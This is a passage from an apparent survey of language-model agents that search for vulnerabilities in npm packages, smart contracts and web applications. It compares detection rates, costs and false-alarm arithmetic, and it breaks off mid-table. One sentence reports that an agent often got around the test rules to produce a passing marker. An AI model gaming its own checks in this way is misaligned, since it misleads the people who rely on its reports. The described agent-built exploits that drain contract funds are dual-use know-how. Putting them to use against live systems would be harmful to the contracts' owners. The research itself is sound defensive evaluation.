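CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis engine, found only 31.3% of 957 known vulnerabilities in npm packages, though this was more than any of the eight other tools tested. To see why, Ghebremichael and colleagues examined a flaw that CodeQL missed in mrk.js, a single 320-line file that turns lightly formatted text into HTML. The package puts link addresses into the page after removing a prefix that would make the browser run the link as code. Its filter recognises only one capitalisation of that prefix, so other capitalisations get through and allow cross-site scripting. A sounder design would parse the address and accept only link types known to be safe.

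CodeQL has to follow the visitor's text from where it enters the package to where it becomes part of a page, and in mrk.js it loses the trail several times:

- The package exports a function that builds and returns another function, and only the inner one accepts the text. CodeQL doesn't recognise it as an entry point.
- The formatting rules sit in a table that the program assembles while running. It loops through the table and calls each rule, so no line of code names the function that comes next.
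- The rule for links hands its result to a function it received as an argument, where CodeQL would expect it to return the result.
- The program picks the function that writes the HTML by looking up a name that it has only just worked out.
- The last step joins pieces of text, which looks harmless to a tool that searches for known dangerous functions.

A programmer or language model reading the file can guess most of these connections from names such as "link" and "href".

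Tools that also try to trigger flaws have further difficulties. They need inputs of the right type, but JavaScript code doesn't declare types. They also need hand-written descriptions of Node.js functions implemented in C++, and parsers that keep up with changes in the language. Several use constraint solvers to work out test inputs. These programs search for values that satisfy a set of conditions, and they often run out of time on text operations.

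JavaScript's dynamic features explain only part of CodeQL's low score, however. When Ghebremichael and colleagues used language-model agents to supply the facts that CodeQL lacked, it found 106 of 162 flaws it had previously missed. It also found nine more in a smaller set used for development. Of these 115 flaws, 84 needed only a better list of the package's entry points and dangerous operations. The other 31 needed repairs to broken links between functions, either as well or instead. CodeQL therefore mainly lacked knowledge of the particular package. Somebody could in principle write that knowledge down by hand, but nobody will do so for the more than three million packages on npm.

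### Results on known flaws

Ni and colleagues ran LLMVD.js on 517 packages with known flaws from two public benchmarks, SecBench.js and VulcaN, and compared it with three research tools that use program analysis. The figures for LLMVD.js count only tests that passed manual review.

| Tool | Flaws confirmed | Share of 517 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMVD.js | 433 | 84% |
| Explode.js, given the vulnerable file | 223 | 43% |
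| FAST | 111 | 21% |
| Explode.js, given the whole package | 61 | 12% |
| NodeMedic-FINE | 42 | 8% |

The often-quoted comparison of 84% with "less than 22%" leaves out the row in which Explode.js was given the flaws' locations. This omission is fair because an auditor of unfamiliar code wouldn't have that information. The table puts NodeMedic-FINE, the tool built by Cassel and colleagues, at a disadvantage because it handles only command and code injection. But even on the 178 packages with those flaws, it confirmed 24%, while LLMVD.js confirmed 87%.

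LLMVD.js did best on path traversal (96%) and command injection (91%), and worse on code injection and prototype pollution (71% each). It failed on eight packages in the benchmarks and the private collection where the older tools succeeded, not counting tests that reviewers rejected. In some of these, the agent found the right line but wrongly concluded that the code already made the input safe. The models in the Berlin experiment made the same mistake with Responsive Lightbox.

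These results all came from GPT-5-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model from August 2025, so its failures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models would miss. An audit cost 8.9 cents per package on average, ranging from about 5 cents for path traversal to 14 cents for prototype pollution. At that average, searching all 17,151 recent packages for one class of flaw would cost roughly $1,500 in model fees. Ni and colleagues don't report how many hours the manual review took.

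### Which parts of the system matter

Ni and colleagues didn't run an ablation, which would have meant removing each of their four agents in turn to measure what it contributes, but their figures allow a rough check on the Judge. On the benchmarks, the Finder produced 1,199 findings and the Judge accepted 1,085. The share in files with a known flaw rose only from 75% to 77%, and the Judge rejected more findings in those files (70) than in other files (44). Some of those 70 rejections may have been correct, since a finding can be in the right file and still be wrong, and some findings elsewhere may be real flaws that the benchmarks don't list. Even so, the Judge was a weak filter, and most of the assurance that findings were real came from running the tests.

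Program analysis may help the agents. Simsek and colleagues thought it essential in 2025. Their system, PoCGen, combines a language model with CodeQL, and it produced working proofs of concept for 63 of 100 sampled flaws, against 16 for a general-purpose agent with the same model. Their ablation results were more mixed. Removing the path that CodeQL traces from input to dangerous operation reduced PoCGen's successes on the full benchmark only from 432 to 421, while removing examples of how to call the vulnerable function reduced them to 196.

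Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini in both systems. On 299 packages, LLMVD.js triggered 268 flaws and PoCGen 253, although PoCGen received the published report of each flaw and LLMVD.js had to find the flaws itself. LLMVD.js was also slightly cheaper. Both the model and the agent's design had changed between the two studies, so the improvement could come from either. Ni and colleagues suspect that CodeQL's output added little to what the model could work out from the code, and that PoCGen's many similar prompts wasted tokens.

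### Why 36 in 260 is not a base rate

The 260 recent packages are a better test of discovery because the researchers didn't know beforehand whether these packages contained flaws. LLMVD.js flagged 112 of them as suspect and triggered an effect in 84, and the reviewers confirmed 36. FAST triggered flaws in two packages, and the other two tools found nothing. The 36 flaws were zero-days if the maintainers didn't already know about them, though all belong to familiar classes.

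The 14% figure can't be generalized to all npm packages, because Ni and colleagues sampled only packages whose code matched certain text patterns. For code injection, a call to a function that runs text as code was enough. For command injection, loading the Node.js module that starts other programs was enough. The patterns for the other two classes were narrower and mostly required input from a web request or similar source close to the dangerous call. Searching the 17,151 recent packages produced 1,651 matches, from which the researchers drew 65 packages of varied size per class.

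| Class | Packages flagged | Tested | Triggered | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 1,004 | 65 | 26 | 17 |
| Code injection | 452 | 65 | 17 | 12 |
| Path traversal | 91 | 65 | 37 | 6 |
| Prototype pollution | 104 | 65 | 4 | 1 |

Equal samples from each class give the rare classes far too much weight. If the validated share in each class held for all the flagged packages, there would be about 360 flaws among the 1,651 matches. That is 22% of the matches and about 2% of all 17,151 packages. So 14% is probably too low for packages that match the patterns and much too high for recent packages in general. The 2% is rough because it rests mainly on 17 command injections, assumes that the sampling by size made no difference, and leaves out every flaw that the patterns or the agents missed.

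Cassel and colleagues ran NodeMedic-FINE, one of the older tools, on 33,011 packages that call the relevant functions and triggered flaws in 766 of them, a little over 2%. At that rate, it would trigger flaws in about three of the 130 recent packages flagged for command or code injection, so finding none is bad but not astonishing. NodeMedic-FINE also relies on software that doesn't support newer JavaScript, so it may have been unable to process some of these packages at all.

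### Checking for memorised flaws

The flaws in the public benchmarks were published before GPT-5-mini's training data ends in May 2024, so the model may have memorised some of them. Ni and colleagues tested for this by disguising 143 benchmark packages. They renamed variables and functions, removed comments, changed the formatting and replaced the packages' names and links, without changing what the code did or the flaws it had. LLMVD.js triggered 108 of the flaws in the original code and 107 in the disguised version.

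The one it missed in the disguised code was in lodash, a widely used collection of helper functions. The agent reported eight findings in the original version, but in the disguised one it searched through 1,046 files, kept returning to the list of file names and used up its 54 steps without reporting anything. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the loss of helpful names and comments. But lodash is so well known that the model may have memorized its flaws, and the disguise would also have kept it from using that memory, so this case doesn't show which explanation is right.

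A second check used the private collection, whose flaws have no CVE records or public proofs of concept. LLMVD.js triggered 244 of 259, or 94%, compared with 49% for NodeMedic-FINE. The packages are on npm, so the model's training data may have included their code, but it is unlikely to have included explanations of the flaws. NodeMedic-FINE had flagged every package in the collection, so the sample is not random. This makes 94% a poor estimate for other packages but doesn't weaken the evidence against memorisation.

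Other studies mostly agree. PoCGen succeeded on 35% of flaws from before its model's training cutoff and 41% of later ones. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports no significant difference in models' reasoning errors between C and C++ flaws published before training and those published after. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) finds no measurable advantage on Linux kernel code that may have been in the training data.

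By contrast, *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that models' scores for explaining vulnerabilities fell by 26.7% when code was changed to look different but behave the same. Prompts with guidance on the class of flaw reduced the drop to 14.5%. LLMVD.js names the class in its prompts and can also run the code, so if it misreads a renamed function, it can still call the function to find out what it does. This may be why disguising the packages lowered its performance so little.

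### Three replies to 36 reports

Ni and colleagues reported all 36 validated flaws to the packages' maintainers, and three had acknowledged them when the paper appeared. The paper doesn't mention any fixes or CVE records for the 36.

This count is early, because the packages came from releases in December 2025 and maintainers had had about four months at most to respond, and probably less. The response is also not unusually low. Cassel and colleagues emailed developers about 289 flaws and received 56 replies, or 19%. At that rate, 36 reports would get about seven replies.

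A developer's silence is weak evidence that a report is wrong. Of the 56 developers who answered Cassel and colleagues, 54 agreed that the flaw was real, and the other two argued that an attacker could never control the input. Developers who thought a report was worthless may have been less likely to answer, so agreement could be lower among the majority who didn't reply. Others may never have seen the email, or may have fixed the code without replying.

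It is also weak evidence of neglect, since all 36 packages had a recent release. A maintainer can release new features every month and still have no working address for security reports. Arpping, by contrast, has no release after July 2022 in Snyk's list, but its last two versions have no known flaws of their own.

Packages with very few users can still have responsive maintainers. Of the 54 packages whose developers confirmed a flaw to Cassel and colleagues, 25 had ten or fewer downloads a week. Thirty-five of the 54 developers had released a fix by the time of the paper, and 12 had asked for more time. The remaining seven agreed that their package needed a fix but said they had no time to write it.

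## Newly deployed smart contracts: how often a scan finds anything

Ni and colleagues preselected their npm packages, so their results are a poorer guide than smart contracts to how often a scan of ordinary code finds anything. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly, and it usually handles money. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and issue digital tokens. The code is usually short and often public, and every computer that runs it from the same starting point gets the same result. Researchers can therefore copy the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and let an agent attack a contract in the copy. If the agent ends up with more money than it started with, the flaw is real. Logic bugs in ordinary software break the unwritten rules for how a program should work, and they rarely give such a clear signal, according to Anthropic's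 *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

### Two flaws in 2,849 contracts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from Anthropic and the research programmes MATS and Anthropic Fellows, published a scan of contracts with no known flaws. They started with every contract that appeared on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain in the six months to 1 October 2025, then narrowed the list in steps.

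| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Appeared between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Had at least one trade in September | 39,000 |
| Has public source code that matches the running program | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 available for trading | 2,849 |

These filters select for money and readable code, not for signs of a flaw. Two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other GPT-5, then made one attempt at each of the 2,849 contracts. An attempt succeeded only if the agent wrote a script that raised the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency, a minimum that rules out tiny profits from price differences.

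Both agents found two flaws, worth a combined $3,694 in the simulation. The first was in a token contract with a public function for estimating rewards. The developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, and each call also credited the caller with extra tokens. The fix is to declare the function read-only and keep the estimate out of the stored balances. The second was an access-control flaw in a service for launching tokens. The service collects trading fees for a beneficiary chosen by the token's creator, but if the creator hadn't named one, anybody could claim to be the beneficiary and withdraw the fees. A default beneficiary, or a check that the field isn't empty, would have prevented this.

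Both flaws were simple mistakes and, as far as anyone knows, zero-days. Reporting them was harder than finding them. The first contract's developers didn't answer, and an anonymous volunteer eventually moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The team found no way to contact the second contract's developer. Four days after the agent found that flaw, an attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

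The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw. The average flaw was worth $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per flaw. That margin is too thin to support firm conclusions from only two finds. Two finds are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2 flaws per scan (95% interval), so the cost per flaw could be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. These costs also exclude the researchers' time. Xiao and colleagues expect better filters and cheaper models to lower the cost.

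### Why the success rate is so much higher on known flaws

The same team also built SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. At least one of ten models produced a working exploit for 207 of them (51%). Memory of published attacks doesn't seem to explain this, because Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 (56%) of the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of 20 such contracts.

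In the scan of ordinary contracts, the success rate was 0.07%, about 700 times lower than in the benchmark. Some of the gap comes from effort, since each model had eight attempts at the benchmark and the score pooled the results of all ten models. But effort can't account for much of it. Even if the agents found only a tenth of the profitable flaws in the 2,849 contracts, there would be just 20 such flaws, and more than 99% of the contracts would have none. The gap exists mainly because every contract in the benchmark has a profitable flaw and very few ordinary contracts do. Attackers may also have emptied some of the weakest contracts before October, which would have removed them from the sample.

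This also limits what a better model could achieve. If the two profitable flaws that the 2025 agents found were half of the total, a perfect agent would have found two more.

The cost per flaw equals the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt finds something. At $1.22 per attempt and a 50% chance, as on the benchmark, finding a flaw costs $2.44. Almost all of the $1,738 in the real scan went to reading contracts in which the agent found nothing.

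### The base-rate arithmetic

A scan that finds little is cheap to act on if every report is right. It becomes expensive if the agent also reports flaws that don't exist, and how expensive depends on three numbers:

- *q*, the prevalence, is the share of contracts that have a flaw;
- *r*, the detection rate, is the share of flawed contracts that the agent reports;
- *f*, the false alarm rate, is the share of sound contracts that the agent reports anyway.

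Of *N* contracts, *qN* have a flaw, and the agent correctly reports *rqN* of them. The remaining (1 − *q*)*N* are sound, and the agent wrongly reports *f*(1 − *q*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct reports by all reports gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rq* ÷ (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Suppose an agent detects half of all flaws (*r* = 50%) and raises a false alarm on one sound contract in 20 (*f* = 5%). These values are invented, but the last row of the table uses the real scan's size and assumes that four of its contracts had a flaw.

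| Contracts scanned | With a flaw | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 2,849 | 4 | 2 | 142 | 1.4% |

The agent is equally good in all three rows. In the first, which resembles a test on flawed contracts and their repaired versions, it looks reliable. In the last, someone would have to check 144 reports to find two flaws. At one to eight hours per report, the false alarms alone would take 142 to about 1,140 hours. For even half of the reports to be correct, the agent could raise at most one false alarm per roughly 1,400 sound contracts.

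A benchmark made up entirely of flawed contracts can't reveal this problem, because it has no sound contracts from which to measure *f*. Some people use "false positive rate" to mean *f*, while others use it to mean the share of reports that are wrong, which changes with how common flaws are. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) lists false positive rates of 80% to 99% for three systems. If these are shares of wrong reports, they could come from a poor auditor or from a decent one with few flaws to find.

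### What testing each finding changes

Suppose the agent must demonstrate each finding on a copy of the blockchain, and this test rejects 99 of every 100 false alarms. The 142 false alarms in the last row fall to between one and two, and precision rises from 1.4% to 58%. If the test rejects 999 in 1,000, precision is 93%. Xiao and colleagues could scan thousands of contracts because this kind of test left them far fewer reports to read.

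A test is more useful when it is harder to cheat. In the npm experiment, reviewers accepted fewer than half of the tests that had passed on recent packages, because the agent had often got around the rules to produce a marker. A profit is harder to fake, because the script has to take the money from a contract running its real code. But the simulation was generous in starting each agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency. Most attackers own far less, although they can often borrow large sums for the length of one transaction.

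Testing also lowers the detection rate, because an agent may understand a flaw but fail to write a working exploit for it. If the test in the example also discarded one of the two real findings, precision would fall from 58% to 41%. A profit test also misses flaws that nobody can profit from, such as one that locks everyone's money in the contract.

These losses matter less to an attacker, who needs one profitable flaw and can discard every failed attempt. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that a defender has to look at the untested findings too. They add that Code4rena, which runs competitions for human auditors, discourages AI-generated submissions because so many are invalid.

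### Scores on auditing contracts in 2026

EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, is the best-known test of whether agents can audit contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them from open competitions. In separate tasks, agents search the code for flaws, repair them, or drain money from a contract on a private blockchain.

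Several teams have since repeated or extended this work. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of model and software on the original flaws and added 22 contracts that attackers had exploited after the release of every model tested. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks from 2026. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 real attacks on nine blockchains. The most recent results are in *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri), from the audit firm Dedaub, which compared agents with eight of the firm's earlier human audits.

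| Test (2026) | Best detection rate | Best exploitation score |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench at release, February | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| EVMbench, rerun in March | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| 22 new attacks, March | 65% | 0% |
| SCONE-bench, 12 new attacks, May | not measured | 100% |
| CyberChainBench, June | 37.5% | 43.7% |
| Dedaub, four audits in the language Solidity, November | 60% | not measured |

Two of these tests, in which exploitation looks easier than detection, gave agents an advantage at exploitation. EVMbench measures exploitation on a selected subset of its flaws, and CyberChainBench tells the agent which function is faulty and what type of flaw it has. When Peng and colleagues removed such hints, five agents failed in all 110 exploitation attempts, although the best agent had correctly described 13 of the 20 flaws for which its reports were graded. Counting only findings with a profitable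 exploit would have excluded every correct report.

In May, however, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 of the new contracts in SCONE-bench, with up to eight attempts at each. The model was stronger than those in the March test, but the conditions also differed. Claude Opus 4.5 had already succeeded in 13 of 20 cases in the original SCONE-bench, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in none of 22 in Peng and colleagues' test. SCONE-bench gave each agent the contract's balances and a tool for finding profitable trades, which may matter as much as the model. The two teams also tested agents on different attacks.

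Training data and errors in the answer key can both distort the detection rates. Most EVMbench flaws were public before the models' training data ended. On CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 36.3% of the older flaws but only 20.9% of those from 2025 onwards, while its exploitation score fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that models remember what people wrote about the older attacks, which helps them name a flaw but not write new code. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, checked part of EVMbench and rejected four of the flaws it lists as high-severity. Two of them depend on a subtraction wrapping round to a huge number, which the contracts' version of Solidity prevents. An agent would lose points for correctly dismissing these flaws.

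GPT-5.5 led CyberChainBench in detection and exploitation, but it produced acceptable fixes for only 23.4% of the contracts in the repair task. To be acceptable, a fix had to stop the original attack and still allow ordinary transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also left the contract usable.

None of the benchmarks reports precision. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't reliably judge findings that the human auditors didn't report. Mansouri's team did check some such findings by hand, reviewing those rated medium or higher among each agent's ten most severe findings per audit. On average, 4.5 of the ten were already in the human report, and about one was a serious flaw that the auditors had missed. The agents had rated the rest as minor. Across the eight projects, the agents found 16 serious flaws that were new to Dedaub, none of them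 critical.

Dedaub sells human audits, so it has an interest in finding that agents can't replace them, but these figures are favourable to the agents. The median detection rate on the Solidity audits rose from 23% in June to 45% in the second run, which used newer models. One short prompt to a leading model cost $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code. The most elaborate system cost about $756 and scored highest, but Mansouri's team had rerun it on only four of the six Solidity audits.

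The agents also benefited from how common flaws were in those eight projects. Human auditors had found 61 serious ones, so almost any thorough search would turn up something real. The contracts in the Binance scan were already running and trading in public, and perhaps one in several hundred had a flaw that could be exploited for profit. If the same agents listed their ten most severe findings for each of those contracts, nearly all of the lists would contain no such flaw.

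## General coding agents: false alarms and unstable results

Most web applications have no test as clear as a profitable attack on a copied smart contract, so a person has to read each report and often try it out. Semgrep, which sells the pattern-matching tool of the same name, had people check all 445 findings from two general coding agents in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). The study is still useful for that reason, although it is now mainly of historical interest because both models have had several successors.

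### Eleven Python web applications

The 11 applications were open source, actively maintained and mostly popular. They ranged from 2,000 to 250,000 lines of Python. Semgrep ran Claude Code (with Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (with o4-mini) on each application, once for each of six vulnerability classes. The table gives the precision, which is the share of findings that were real flaws.

| Class | Claude Code | Codex |
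|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| All | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

(In server-side request forgery, a visitor makes the server fetch an address of the visitor's choosing.)

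Semgrep reports an "86% false positive rate" for Claude Code, meaning that 86% of its findings were wrong. Nobody measured the share of sound code that it flagged.

The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms. It included a claim that someone had reported several flaws of the named class and an instruction to find them all. This could lead an agent to keep searching until something looks wrong, even in an application with no such flaw. Semgrep didn't try a neutral prompt, so the size of any effect is unknown.

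Many of the wrong findings were harmless advice, such as to use a parameterised query where the existing query was already safe. But some of the suggested repairs did damage, including several that broke the page by escaping text a second time in JavaScript that was already correct.

Semgrep concluded that the agents understood context well but had trouble following input through several files to a dangerous operation. The main evidence that they understood context is that 22% of Claude Code's findings were correct for IDOR, the access-control flaw for which GitHub later wrote staged prompts. But ten of the 13 correct findings came from a single application, where all of its IDOR findings were correct. In the other ten applications, three of 49 were correct, or 6%, about the same as for SQL injection.

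Claude Code's model fees came to $114, or about $2.50 per real flaw found. At one hour each, the low end of Aniszczyk and colleagues' estimate, reviewing its 284 false alarms would take about seven working weeks.

### Identical runs, different findings

Semgrep also ran the IDOR search three times on each of three of the applications. In one, identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. In another, each run reported flaws that the other two didn't.

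Semgrep suspects that the agent filled its context. When an agent has read more code than its context can hold, it replaces earlier material with a summary and loses function names and file paths. This explanation is plausible, but Semgrep didn't test it. The variation creates work for teams that track findings in software, which may mark a finding as fixed when it disappears and then open a new ticket when a later run finds it again.

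Newer models still report different bugs from run to run. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search 20 repositories for bugs of every kind, not only security flaws, and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times. The share of known bugs that each model found barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But on average, only 57% of the findings in one Luna run also appeared in another. For Muse Spark, the figure was 63%.

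*HoF-Bench* (2026), a test built on flaws that an AI system had discovered, sensibly recommends that evaluators publish cumulative results over repeated runs, together with the number of findings that someone has to review. Without that number, an agent can improve its detection rate simply by reporting more. As with the WordPress plugins, repeated runs help only with flaws that the agent sometimes finds.

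### Small local models against Bandit

In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (June 2026) tested models small enough to run on a gaming laptop. The models were gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5, all more than a year old at the time. Their program, Snitch, sends a model one Python file at a time with a fixed prompt. Unlike an auditing agent, the model can't open other files or choose its next step, though the paper calls Snitch an agent.

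For comparison, the researchers used Bandit, a free rule-based scanner for Python. They treated its medium- and high-severity warnings as the flaws to find, and gave a model half a point for a partial match.

| Repository | Lines | Bandit warnings | Best detection rate | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaverhabits, a habit tracker | 9,124 | 4 | 25% | 28% to 88% |
| Fail2ban, which blocks repeated failed logins | 34,569 | 37 | 3% | 14% to 80% |
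| Yum, a retired package manager for Linux | 58,123 | 0 | undefined | 40% to 89% |

The false positive rate here is the share of findings unmatched by Bandit that reviewers judged to be misunderstandings. The paper's text gives a range of 49% to 90%, which doesn't match its table. The paper also lists a detection rate of zero for Yum, although Bandit reported nothing there for the models to find.

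The most common error was misreading ordinary configuration code. Python programmers often keep passwords for local testing in a separate file called .env, which the program reads when it starts. The models repeatedly reported this as passwords leaking into the live product. They also mistook licence texts and comments for errors, and often gave file names or line numbers that didn't exist. Some of these mistakes happened because the models saw only one file at a time, but that doesn't explain why a model reported `calendar.MONDAY`, Python's constant for Monday, as a hard-coded secret.

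### Can another scanner serve as the answer key?

A low score against Bandit partly measures disagreement with Bandit, because Yohn and colleagues counted all 41 of its warnings as correct. Several of the warnings about Fail2ban concern starting other programs through the system shell, but Fail2ban has to run commands to change firewall settings. A model that correctly judged such a command to be safe would have lost points. The models also suggested a few flaws that Bandit had missed, including a possible path traversal in Beaverhabits, and got no credit for them. The researchers acknowledge that relying on a single scanner may be a weakness.

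Other scanners make many mistakes too. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested four of them on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. CodeQL flagged 97% of the flawed programs, but also 68% of the sound ones. SonarQube flagged 95% of the sound programs, yet about half of its warnings were right, because about half of the programs were flawed.

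Xiong and Zhang checked 50 of CodeQL's warnings on real Java projects and found that 31 were false. If those 50 warnings were used as the answer key, an agent that found all 19 real flaws and made no mistakes would have a measured detection rate of 38%.

Snyk's first benchmark used the company's own scanner as the reference. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that instead uses 108 flaws in 20 web applications, each confirmed with a proof of concept. Snyk's scanner found 89 of them and Claude Code with the model Opus 5 found 85, with 73 in common. If the scanner's findings had been the reference, the scanner would have scored 100%, and the 12 flaws that only Claude Code found would have counted as false alarms. The new reference isn't neutral either, because Tal and colleagues all work for Snyk and used AI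 models to plant some of the flaws.

A scanner's output is therefore a reasonable list of places for people to check, especially when combined with other tools' findings. An evaluation that treats this output as ground truth without checking it will penalise an agent for correct answers wherever the scanner is wrong.

### RepoAudit: three kinds of bug and a check on every path

A general coding agent has to decide what to look for and when the evidence for a bug is strong enough to report. *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves much less of this to the model. It searches for only three kinds of bug: using a pointer that points to nothing, failing to release memory, and using memory after releasing it. Each has an exact definition, so the system doesn't need to work out which parties are trusted.

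RepoAudit first uses ordinary software to list every place where a bug could start, such as a line that sets a pointer to null. The model then follows that value through one function at a time, moving to another function only if the value reaches it. Before RepoAudit reports a path, a parser verifies that the steps can occur in the claimed order, and the model looks for contradictions between the conditions along the way.

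Suppose one function leaves a pointer empty when a setting is off, and another function uses the pointer only when the setting is on. Each function looks suspicious alone, but the program can't crash this way if the setting never changes in between. The last check is meant to discard a report of this crash.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit produced 51 reports on 15 projects that averaged 251,000 lines each. Forty reports were correct, a precision of 78%, and they included all 21 bugs that Guo and colleagues had taken from earlier studies. An audit cost $2.54 and took 26 minutes on average. When the researchers switched off RepoAudit's checks, false alarms rose from 11 to 38. If correct reports stayed at 40, precision fell to about 51%.

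A later scan of nine more projects found 185 new bugs, with a precision of 86%. Developers had confirmed 95 of them and fixed another 79 by the time of the paper. More than four fifths of the bugs were in two projects, libuv and memcached, and almost all the bugs in each were of one kind. The 174 confirmed or fixed bugs may therefore mostly be repeats of a few mistakes. Many such bugs only cause a crash or waste memory, which may or may not matter for security.

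These results can't be compared directly with Semgrep's 14%, because the languages, bugs and models all differ. The test with the checks switched off is better evidence, because everything else stayed the same.

### Which design choices remove false alarms

Xiong and Zhang studied checking separately by giving agents the scanners' warnings and asking whether each one was real. One of the Java programs stores a visitor's text in a table under one name and a fixed text under another, then puts the fixed text into a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep's scanner both warn of command injection because they don't track which entry the program takes out. Someone reading the code can see that the visitor's text never reaches the command.

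At least one of the four scanners flagged 98.3% of the safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked the warnings using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model open files and run commands, and only 6.3% of the safe programs still had a warning. The figure was 23% when the model had to give its verdict in a single answer. In Semgrep's test, 86% of Sonnet 4's findings were wrong. The benchmark programs are much simpler than real applications, but the contrast suggests that the model was better at judging a specific claim than at searching a whole application for flaws it had been told were there.

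Xiong and Zhang removed abilities one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used 50 CodeQL warnings from five C and C++ projects, in versions newer than the model's training data.

| Setup | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 96% |
| Without access to configuration files | 98% |
| Without tools for checks such as arithmetic | 88% |
| Without several rounds of work | 70% |
| Without opening other files | 44% |
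| Single answer, given the flagged file | 68% |
| Single answer, given every file the full agent had opened | 70% |

Each warning is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large drop without access to other files fits the errors in Snitch, which had the same restriction. In the last row, giving the model all the relevant files at once was hardly better than giving it one, so the agent's advantage came mostly from choosing what to look at next based on what it had just read.

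Working as an agent didn't help every model. DeepSeek Chat did slightly worse as an agent than when it gave a single answer. In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed a warning in its single answer but accepted the same warning as an agent. The agent had often drifted from the warning to other concerns, such as error messages that reveal too much or missing cookie settings. A checking agent should therefore assess only the warning it was given.

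Filtering also discards real flaws. The best combination on the OWASP Benchmark wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411, or 22%. It dismissed less than 3% of the SQL injections, command injections and cross-site scripting flaws, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. In those last two categories, no hostile input reaches a dangerous line, and the agent has to know which algorithms are unsafe.

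On the real Java projects, GPT-5 in the agent software OpenHands recognised 93% of the false alarms, the study's highest figure for those projects, but the same run dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands recognised only 68% of the false alarms but dismissed about a tenth of the real flaws. Using such verdicts to decide which reports to read first is safer than using them to delete reports.

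### Where agents stood in late 2026

For *VulnGym*, a test from the second half of 2026, Ji, Liu and colleagues collected 184 published security advisories for popular open-source projects. Even with the advisory's title and description, the best agent located the flaw in only seven of the 31 hardest cases (23%).

This figure is a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do. Ji and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their agents could read the code but not run it. An agent also had to name the place where input enters and the place where the damage happens, each to within five lines. In 62% of the failures, the agent had found at least one of the right files. Tal and colleagues saw a similar effect with Codex Security, OpenAI's security scanner. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it named the right file for 80 of their 108 flaws but met their two-line rule for only 34. A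 maintainer could probably work with many of the reports that such a rule rejects.

The software around the model also mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash located seven of the 31 flaws when run in OpenHands but three when run in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 located two in OpenHands and four in Claude Code. With so few cases, some of the variation may be chance.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used flaws from their employer, Airbnb, to test security review agents. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb engineers had reported the flaws, and developers had fixed them. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept only cases in which a model could confirm that the flaw was present just before the fix and gone just afterwards. The resulting answer key doesn't depend on a scanner, and models are unlikely to have memorised it.

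Agents either searched the repository as it was before the fix or reviewed the code change that had introduced the flaw.

| Model | Found in the repository | Found in the code change |
|---|---|---|
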